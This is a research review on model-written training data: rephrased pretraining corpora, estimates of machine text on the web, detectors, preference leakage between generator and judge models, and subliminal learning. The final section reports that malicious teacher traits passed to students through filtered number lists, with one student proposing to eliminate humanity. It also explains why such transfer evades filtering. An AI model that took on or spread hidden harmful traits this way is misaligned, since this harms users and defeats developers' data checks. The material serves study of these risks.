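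Better simulators seem to train better assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained simulators on real conversations to form a hidden opinion of each answer before replying, and assistants learned more from them than from prompted simulators. Phan and colleagues built a simulator from real conversations and users' own reports of what they were thinking, and rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviours, such as shifting demands and refusing to clarify. Agents that practised with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The advantage held with all nine unfamiliar simulated users, but these may share habits that real users lack.

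## Free text: synthetic documents and machine-written web pages

Model-written prose gets into training data in two ways. Developers have models write new documents or rewrite old ones for pretraining, and web crawlers collect pages that people wrote with a model's help. Developers choose the generator, the prompt and the share of generated text for synthetic documents, so experiments can compare those choices. Nobody records which crawled pages a model helped write, so researchers can only estimate how many there are.

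### Style and structure

Das and colleagues compared texts that people and models wrote for the same purpose. In one dataset, GPT-4 received a person's social media post, a label such as "fun", and an instruction to write something similar. Classifiers scored both posts for formality, emotion, irony and metaphor. GPT-4's posts were more formal and more metaphorical, even though each prompt included the human post as an example. One person wrote "Guysss please sponsor me", and the matching GPT-4 post ended with "Please consider sponsoring me!" In posts meant to be fun, GPT-4 expressed more joy and less irony than people did.

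The researchers also compared how longer human and machine texts are organised. They used a parser to split each text into phrases and mark the relations between them, such as elaboration or evaluation, then counted small recurring patterns of relations. These patterns varied more between domains in human texts than in machine texts. In Yelp reviews, for example, people wrote more about the order of events and their opinion of them, while models gave more general background. A generated corpus that covers many genres may therefore have less structural variety than its list of genres suggests.

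To look for second-order effects, they trained RoBERTa on either human posts or GPT-4's to recognise a post's social label, then tested it on human posts. Training on GPT-4's posts lowered the F1 score by between 0 and 0.2, depending on the label. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The loss tended to be larger for labels where the human and machine posts differed more in style. The correlation between the loss and the difference in style was 0.75 for joy, 0.76 for neutral tone, 0.80 for metaphor and 0.81 for sadness.

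Each correlation is based on only a few labels, and the researchers tested the five attributes that differed most between the human and machine posts. Some labels may be hard for GPT-4 to write for, which would both change the style and weaken the classifier. To show that style causes the loss, an experiment would need to change only the style of the posts.

### Rewritten pages and generated textbooks

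Developers who generate pretraining documents mostly use one of two methods. In rephrasing, a language model is prompted to rewrite a web page, for example in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers, and the facts come from the page. In the other method, the model starts from a list of topics or keywords and turns each one into an outline and then into chapters, so it supplies most of the facts as well as the wording.

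Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, which made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training data. The rest was unfiltered web text. They measured each model's loss on human-written English from a range of sources.

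Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were notably worse. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbooks helped less. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one third textbooks overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, while one trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than the web-only model.

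To predict what would happen at larger scales, Kang and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

to each mixture, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The lowest E came from the mixture with one third encyclopaedia-style rephrasing. Simpler versions of the formula predicted the largest training runs to within about 0.4%, but those runs were still far smaller than the ones behind leading models.

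In a finer search, the best share of encyclopaedia-style text was about 30%. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The search included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so 30% is a rough figure.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that a much larger share worked best. They had a 1-billion-parameter generator rewrite high-quality web pages in four teaching formats, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter students on 21 billion tokens. They averaged the students' scores on 12 benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

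| Format | Rewritten pages only | Half rewritten pages, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

DCLM, the best web corpus the researchers tested, scored 13.77 on its own. Every half-and-half mixture of web and rewritten text scored higher, but only the maths problems did so without any web text. Mixtures with 10% to 90% rewritten text all beat DCLM, and the best ones contained 60% to 80%.

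The two studies probably disagree about the best share because they measured different things. Loss on human prose rises when a student model learns a different style, while many benchmarks reward short answers to questions, which resemble the rewritten pages. In one comparison, pages rewritten as tables raised the score on a reading comprehension test by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding web text mainly restored this kind of common-sense ability. The best share therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

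Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful for training. Training on high-quality web pages alone gave a score of 11.82. Replacing half of them with tutorials made from low-quality pages raised it to 12.99, although training on the low-quality pages in their original form gave only 8.83. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so part of the benefit they found may come from improving low-quality pages.

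Documents composed around a topic did worse in this study too. Two older collections of rewritten web pages scored about 13.5, while Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks and articles, scored 10.33, and SYNTH, the corpus built from Wikipedia articles, scored 10.03. These collections differ in many other ways, so the gap only weakly supports rephrasing.

### Why larger generators don't write better training data

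In both studies, using a larger generator helped only up to a modest size. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training text than a 3-billion one, but that a 70-billion one did no better, and did worse on encyclopaedia-style text. Niklaus and colleagues found no benefit beyond about 1 billion parameters. Training on maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter generator gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for a 27-billion one. Rephrasing may need only a small model because the source page already contains the facts.

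The variety of the generated text seemed to matter more than how closely it followed instructions. In a sample of maths problems, all of Qwen 3's outputs had the required problem and solution sections, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 over the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the heading "Problem:". Even if every other output began differently, the effective number of openings would be only about 11. Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity template collapse and consider it the reason for Qwen 3's lower score. However, a shared heading is a shallow similarity, and across model families the link between uniform formatting and lower scores was weak (a correlation of −0.29). SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting,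 which could explain some of its advantage.

### How much of the web is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how common machine-written text is on the web. It is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

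The figure counts pages, not words, and a page that a model only edited counts as much as one it wrote from scratch. It also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and sites that crawlers can't reach, including much of social media.

The share of machine text varies by language and type of site. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was also higher on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most central ones (11.6%), so a corpus built mainly from prominent sites will contain less machine text.

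The researchers used two detectors. Open Pangram is a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising that model's predictions are to a second one, because machine text tends to be unusually predictable.

Both detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that models wrote. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran the detectors on pages crawled before 2022, when the web contained very little model-written text, and treated every flag as an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the pages entirely in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they used collections of text known to be machine-written. Open Pangram detected 72% of the fully generated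 English texts in one collection but only 36% of texts in other languages.

With a false alarm rate e and a detection rate s, the flagged share f and the true share θ are related by

f = sθ + e(1 − θ), so θ = (f − e)/(s − e).

If Open Pangram flagged 25% of English pages, for example, the true share would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. The researchers' model makes the same correction but combines both detectors and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

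The resulting range of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty. In the model, Binoculars was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. For pages without English, the correction nearly triples the flagged share. It relies on a detection rate measured on text from 2023 models in a few languages, not including Spanish, French or Japanese. Some errors lower the estimate, such as the detectors' tendency to miss the same texts.

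A simpler study, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), gives a much lower figure. It used Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages, also from Common Crawl. In July 2026, one page in ten showed signs of AI writing or substantial editing, according to Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup*. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026). The overall share is lower because a crawl also collects pages that have been online for years.

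Pew did not correct for detector errors, but that alone does not convincingly explain the gap between 10% and 32.8%. Pew flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it used a stricter detector setting, which would also miss more machine-written text. For both studies to be right, that setting would have to catch only about 28% of machine-written or machine-edited English pages. The share of such pages is certainly large and rising, but its exact size is still uncertain.

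### From the web into a training corpus

Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, so a page in the archive may not become training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this filtering on pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. A reproduction of the filters behind FineWeb, an open pretraining corpus, kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and the researchers found one maze page in FineWeb itself.

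The maze text came from a simple program that strings words together, not from a language model. Fluent model-written pages probably pass filters far more often, since their grammar doesn't distinguish them from human writing. Some filters may even favour them. For instance, the classifier that selected web pages for Olmo 3 was trained partly on model-written conversations as examples of good text.

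Choosing scholarly sources no longer guarantees human-written text either. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested proofs from papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work, and flagged 17.6% of those from August 2026 as AI-generated. The detector flagged only 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise.

### Detecting machine text in a corpus

A developer with a mixed corpus needs to know how much machine text it contains before paying to train on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring the corpus as a whole, so that errors on single documents average out. Their method uses three statistics:

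1. The variety of vocabulary, which tends to be lower in generated text.
2. How quickly the frequency of words and phrases falls from the common to the rare, since models underuse rare ones.
3. How much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document. They usually disagree less about machine text.

The developer first computes these statistics for text written before language models were common. If f is the list of three values for the new corpus, μ their average in the old text, and Σ a matrix of how they vary together there, the score is

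s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

This distance is measured in units of normal variation. The matrix also keeps two statistics that rise and fall together from being counted twice. The developer then scores many samples of clean text and sets the alarm threshold at a score that only 5% of them exceed.

In tests on clean text from six domains, this procedure raised false alarms 4.4% to 6.7% of the time, while a cruder way of setting the threshold raised them up to 21.1% of the time. The score also ranked corpora by their share of artificial text, with a correlation of 0.93. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97, but the artificial text in that test came from six repetitive templates that the researchers wrote by hand. When small language models wrote the text, the score ranked a generated document above a human-written one 81% to 97% of the time, in tests with only 12 documents of each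 kind.

It is unclear whether removing the flagged text would help a student model. In the only experiment on this, a small model learned at least seven of eight invented facts even though 70% of its data was artificial, so there was no damage to repair. Removing three quarters of the data also deleted some of the facts, and the model then recalled only five or six.

Myakala and colleagues list further limits. They tested only English and didn't compare their method with existing detectors such as Binoculars. They also didn't test the output of models trained on generated text. That output may have lost more of its rare content. Computing the third statistic took 155 to 294 processor-core days per billion tokens, though graphics processors would be faster. The method may also flag simple human prose, such as writing by non-native speakers or text in plain language, and removing such prose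 would make the corpus less diverse.

### Training without knowing the source

Developers may still be able to limit the influence of machine text they can't identify. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. In their simplest case, a learner estimates an average over many rounds. In each round after the first, a share α of the new data comes from the learner's previous estimate, and the learner can't distinguish those examples from the rest.

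If the learner gives all its data equal weight, the variance of its estimate after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t when α is at most one half, and to 1/t^(2(1−α)) when α is larger. With α at 0.75, a hundred rounds reduce the variance roughly tenfold instead of a hundredfold. When nearly all the new data is synthetic, giving extra weight to the first round, which contains only natural data, works better than weighting all the data equally.

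Classification can go wrong more seriously. The standard approach is to pick the rule that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far. Amin and colleagues show that this approach can stop improving, even on a very simple problem, once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. They also construct algorithms that keep improving whenever that share is below 100%, but they don't limit how much computation the algorithms need, so these are not yet practical for training a language model.

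## When the model that writes the data is related to the model that judges the result

A student that trains on another model's answers picks up that model's style, and many judges favour text that resembles their own. When one model both writes the training data and judges the student, the student can therefore score well for sounding like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues named this effect and ran the main experiments on it in *Preference Leakage* (2025, revised 2026). Preference leakage occurs when a student's scores are inflated because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

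### How a generator's style reaches the judge

Suppose a generator starts every letter with a one-line summary and puts the key facts in bold. A developer trains one student on thousands of these letters, and it learns to write the same way. The developer trains a second student on letters from another generator, which writes plain paragraphs. The first generator then judges the two students' letters. When two letters are equally good, it tends to choose the one with the summary and bold type, so the developer concludes that the first dataset was better.

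The judge wrote neither letter, so this is not ordinary self-preference. The student may also come from a different company than the judge, and you can't tell from its name which model wrote its training data.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and a judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output. Or they can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do. Models in the same family usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining data.

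### The preference leakage score

To measure leakage, the researchers train two students, each on a different model's answers, and have both of those models judge the students against each other. Write w₁₁ for the share of comparisons that student 1 wins when model 1 judges, and w₁₂ for its share when model 2 judges. Their average is a₁. For student 2, w₂₂ is its share with its own generator as judge, and a₂ is its average over both judges. The preference leakage score is

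½ [(w₁₁ − a₁)/a₁ + (w₂₂ − a₂)/a₂].

Suppose judge 1 gives student 1 60% of the wins and judge 2 gives it 45%. The average is 52.5%, and judge 1's figure is 7.5/52.5, or 14.3%, higher. If there are no ties, student 2 wins 55% under judge 2, its own generator, and 40% under judge 1. The average is 47.5%, and judge 2's figure is 7.5/47.5, or 15.8%, higher. The score is the mean of these two percentage differences, about 15%.

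For evenly matched students, the score is roughly the gap between the two judges' win rates, here 15 percentage points. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is much better, and would give about 23% if the average win rates were 80% and 20%.

A difference in quality that both judges' ratings reflect doesn't by itself make the score positive. But the score doesn't identify which judge is biased. If one model rates detailed text higher and the other rates brief text higher, and each writes the kind it rates higher, the score is positive even though each judge applies its own standard consistently. Determining whether either judge is wrong requires an outside standard, such as human choices.

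### Results by model and relation

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then trained copies of two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' output. The three generators then judged the students' answers to Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805. The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

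| Pair of related models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was clear in every pair that included Gemini and absent when Llama was paired with GPT-4o or Claude. To find out which judges were responsible, three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority choices of these three people, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. *Play Favorites* (2025), which did not involve this kind of training, also found that Llama judges did not favour their own model family.

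Repeating the experiment three times changed the scores little, and the high scores are very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Rewording the judge's prompt had a larger effect, raising the Arena-Hard score for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, so differences of a few points between conditions mean little. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, where a Qwen3 8B student had an average score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

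Smaller students tended to have higher scores, though not consistently. Among the Qwen 2.5 students, the score was 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% at 3 billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. The researchers suspect that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

The experiments on the relation between generator and judge, and on the kind and share of generated data, used only Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows the scores for each relation.

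| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student of GPT-4o wrote answers, a new student trained on them, and GPT-4o judged the new student. The other side of the comparison used the same procedure with Gemini. The judge's preferred style remained almost intact after the second round of training. A developer who trains on the output of a little-known open model could get inflated scores from a judge whose output was used to train that open model.

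In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used older and weaker judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge that often guesses pulls every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the score, so noisier judging, rather than the more distant relation, may explain part of the fall from 8.9% to 2.8%.

### Generated text leaks more than preference labels

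The score also depended heavily on the kind of data the student received. It was 23.6% when the researchers trained a student on the generator's answers. It was 5.2% when they fine-tuned a student on human-written examples, then used DPO to train it on pairs of existing answers that the generator had only labelled. When they put four of the generator's examples in the prompt without training the student on them, the score was −2.7%.

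A plausible reason is that an answer shows the generator's style in every sentence, while a preference label only records a choice between two texts that other models wrote. For this route, model-written answers are therefore a greater risk than model-written preferences. The size of the difference is less certain, because the training method and starting point changed along with the data.

The DPO result also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, where the student can keep moving towards what the judge rewards. Li and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, or the use of the same model for both kinds of data, as in Olmo 3, where Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and later scored the student's.

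Diluting the generated text reduced leakage. The researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and took 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers from the generator, filling the rest with answers written by humans or other models. The leakage score rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

### Why judges don't recognise their students

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so recognition seems unlikely to explain why a judge would favour its student. When the researchers asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its output, the judges were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When they had to pick their student's answer out of two, accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 52.0%. Yet BERT, a small language model, identified which of three students had written an answer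 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The classifier's task was easier because it trained on 80% of the answers, each labeled with the correct student. The judges saw no such examples, and a model has no record of which models later trained on its output. The test therefore shows that the students' answers contain distinctive features, but it does not rule out that a judge could learn to recognize them. A judge can also prefer a text's layout or find the text predictable without knowing where it came from.

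To find out which features matter, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers before they were judged, removing distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
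| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Style and formatting evidently contribute to leakage. But the three rewrites probably overlap, since any rewriting by Qwen replaces some of the student's style with Qwen's. The researchers report no test that combined all three, so it is unclear whether the remaining leakage came from leftover style or from the content.

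Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found the same pattern for self-preference. They measured it as the share of comparisons a judge awarded to its own answers minus the share a panel of other models awarded to those answers. Rewriting all the answers in an "attractive" style cut self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

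Leakage also depends on the type of question. In Li and colleagues' breakdown, it was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, where several answers can be acceptable. A sentence after these results states that leakage is more significant for objective questions, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the paper's heading, results and conclusion all indicate that it is greater for subjective ones.

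### Evidence from real rankings

The conditions for leakage are common. The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as the judge and ranked models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Evidence that this overlap changed the rankings is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of LMArena, where people vote on answers. The three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Preview, the judge itself, ranked one place higher.

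With 41 models on both lists, a shift of one place could have many causes. The three Vicunas are close relatives, so they count as little more than one case. Their training answers came from ChatGPT, so the judge is a different model from the same family as the generator.

Even so, a small bias could matter on a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found that the median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 percentage points. Their family effect of 6.7 points, measured without any training on a related model's text, was larger than eight of the nine gaps. This compares only sizes, since they didn't re-rank the leaderboard.

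Research on search engines provides better evidence that a reused judge can mislead. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) studied systems submitted to a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The competition used Umbrela, a tool in which a language model rates how relevant a document is to a query. When the researchers also used Umbrela to reorder each system's results, the results improved by human assessors' standards. But Umbrela greatly overrated the improved systems, giving twelve of them more than 0.95 out of 1 when their human-based scores were between 0.68 and 0.72.

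Umbrela and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs of reordered systems, more than twice the rate for the original systems. This is an extreme case because the judge was part of the system, so its preferences affected the results directly rather than through training. Its ratings helped improve the systems but couldn't also be used to measure the improvement.

### Later tests

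*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) looked for leakage with current models and found none. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 exchanges in which a coach gives feedback to dental hygiene students. The researchers trained Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is related to the generator, and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models' feedback on seven measures, such as correctness and safety.

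If training on more Claude text increased leakage, Claude's scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. Seven measures and two trained models gave 14 comparisons. Three showed a statistically reliable change in the predicted direction, six showed one in the opposite direction, and five showed none. No measure changed as predicted for both models.

This is weak evidence against leakage. Claude wrote all of the training data at every size, so even the smallest set may have been enough to teach its style. The researchers did not train a model on another generator's text for comparison. For correctness and completeness, the judges compared each answer with one that Claude had written, so GPT may also have rewarded resemblance to Claude. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores were also unusual on several measures, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it an imperfect control.

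*ConceptMix++* (2025) checked for leakage more directly, in a different setting. It used GPT-4o both to refine the prompts given to three image generators and to score the images. When InternVL3-8B refined the prompts instead and GPT-4o remained the final judge, the gains were nearly identical. Leakage may be less likely here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the judge's feedback shaped a prompt, and little of the judge's writing style can carry over into an image.

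Leakage also depends on whether the judge favours its own kind of text, and the evidence from newer models is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of the eight judges ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. But in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave them slightly larger leads of 0.39 and 0.35, so Claude models were probably better on that test. The leakage that Li and colleagues measured with models from 2024 may therefore differ in size with a current judge.

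### Correcting a related judge

A developer who has to use a related judge can try to correct its verdicts. Li and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, measuring GPT-4's bias on comparisons that people had labelled. Their measure, error bias, is the difference between two error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly chose the related answer in 30 of 100 comparisons where people preferred the unrelated one, and wrongly rejected it in 12 of 100 where people preferred it. The error bias would be 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points.

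| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It uses a separate set of comparisons to estimate how strongly the judge favours the related answer in each kind of situation, then adjusts new verdicts by that amount. Paraphrasing didn't help, although rewriting had roughly halved the leakage score for one pair of models in the earlier experiment.

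The paper describes the data for this test in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, one of the two answers came from a student of GPT-4. According to the appendix, GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the appendix is right, the test would mostly measure whether GPT-4 prefers its own answers, so the fall from 17.8 to 7.3 is only tentative evidence that calibration reduces leakage.

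### Choosing an independent judge

The alternative is to keep the evaluating model out of training. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues did this for a tool that ranks children's stories (*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, 2026). Gemma 2 9B wrote 33,052 stories, each for a given age, moral and culture. Llama 3.1 8B scored how well the stories reflected the culture, and the researchers used those scores for training. Yi 1.5 9B supplied scores only for the final test.

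Measured against Yi's judgments, a random order of the stories scored 0.571, and a perfect order would score 1. Sorting them by Llama's scores reached 0.689, about 28% of the way from random to perfect. Some of what one judge scores highly therefore also scores highly with a judge from another family, and the remaining gap comes from noise or from preferences the two don't share. The best ranking program reached 0.771, but it's unclear why it did better, because the paper describes it both as trained with Llama's help and as used off the shelf. Nahhas and colleagues never used one judge in both roles, so their results don't show how much inflation they prevented by using separate judges.

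The judge needs to be independent of the student, of the model that generated the student's training data and, given the inheritance result, of that generator's own teachers. *CoEval* (2026) requires judges to come from different vendors than the model they score, which stops a model from judging its own family. But the rule would still allow GPT-4o to judge a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers, and that arrangement produced some of the highest leakage scores.

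Developers often can't check this, because few companies disclose what their models trained on. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that distillation can make models agree because they inherited the same way of deciding. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how shared data could do this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same collection of generated dialogues. Self-preference was then 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions. The researchers attribute the difference to shared data, which they say makes models write and judge more alike. If so, a judge from another company may still favour a student that learned from the same dataset.

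When a model's history is unknown, its behaviour gives some indication of its independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly models behave, adjusting for the agreement that accurate models would show anyway. Judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Before relying on a judge, a developer could measure its similarity to both the student and the generator in this way. The developer could also run two judges with different histories and see whether they rank the students differently.

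Basing judgments on the source material instead of the judge's preferences may also help. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for scoring reports, resisted circular judgments when it used a different model family and tied its questions and answers to specific documents, but the result doesn't separate the effects of these two precautions.

Dietz and colleagues recommend human assessors for important comparisons. When models judge, they suggest reserving one model family for evaluation only or, better, taking a majority vote of several judges and excluding any related to the system under test. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a weighted panel of judges on image captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and scored one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each captioner's quality, the researchers found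 that every model favoured its own captions and some also favoured those of related models. They suspect that shared components and overlapping instruction data caused this preference for related models.

The panel reduced these biases without losing agreement with human judgments. But like rotating judges, a panel can't cancel a preference its members share, for example because they learned from the same generator.

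## Traits that pass through data unrelated to them

A student picks up its teacher's visible habits, such as headings and bold type, which a developer can find in the data and rewrite. It can also pick up traits that a reader can't find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

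### The owl experiment

The researchers gave GPT-4.1, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. A typical request in such experiments is to continue a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, with up to ten more and no other text. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything else. The researchers then trained the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining requests and replies, without the system prompt.

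According to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time. Students of a neutral teacher did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the result. Harmful traits also passed from teachers that gave malicious answers, even though the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teachers' output. Their students gave unethical answers more often, and one proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

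Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that generated the numbers identifies the trait behind them no better than chance. Another control shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's replies, keeping the numbers but breaking up their sequences. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the presence of a few particular numbers can't explain most of the effect in that model.

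The effect was also weak or absent when the teacher and student had different base models (the models developers fine-tune to make others). This suggests that the numbers didn't contain a hidden message about owls that any model could learn from, because such a message should work whatever the base model.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start with the same parameters. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gives the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

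ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or sideways. If the teacher also acquired its trait in one training step, δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. The student's step then also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged, whatever the prompts were about.

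Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its fondness for owls equals a, and its number output equals a + 2b. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.3, so its number output becomes 0.3. When a student with the same starting parameters is trained to match this output, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises its a by 0.03 and its b by 0.06. The student becomes fonder of owls without any data about them. If the student had different internal connections, so that its number output equaled −a + 2b, the same step would lower a by 0.03.

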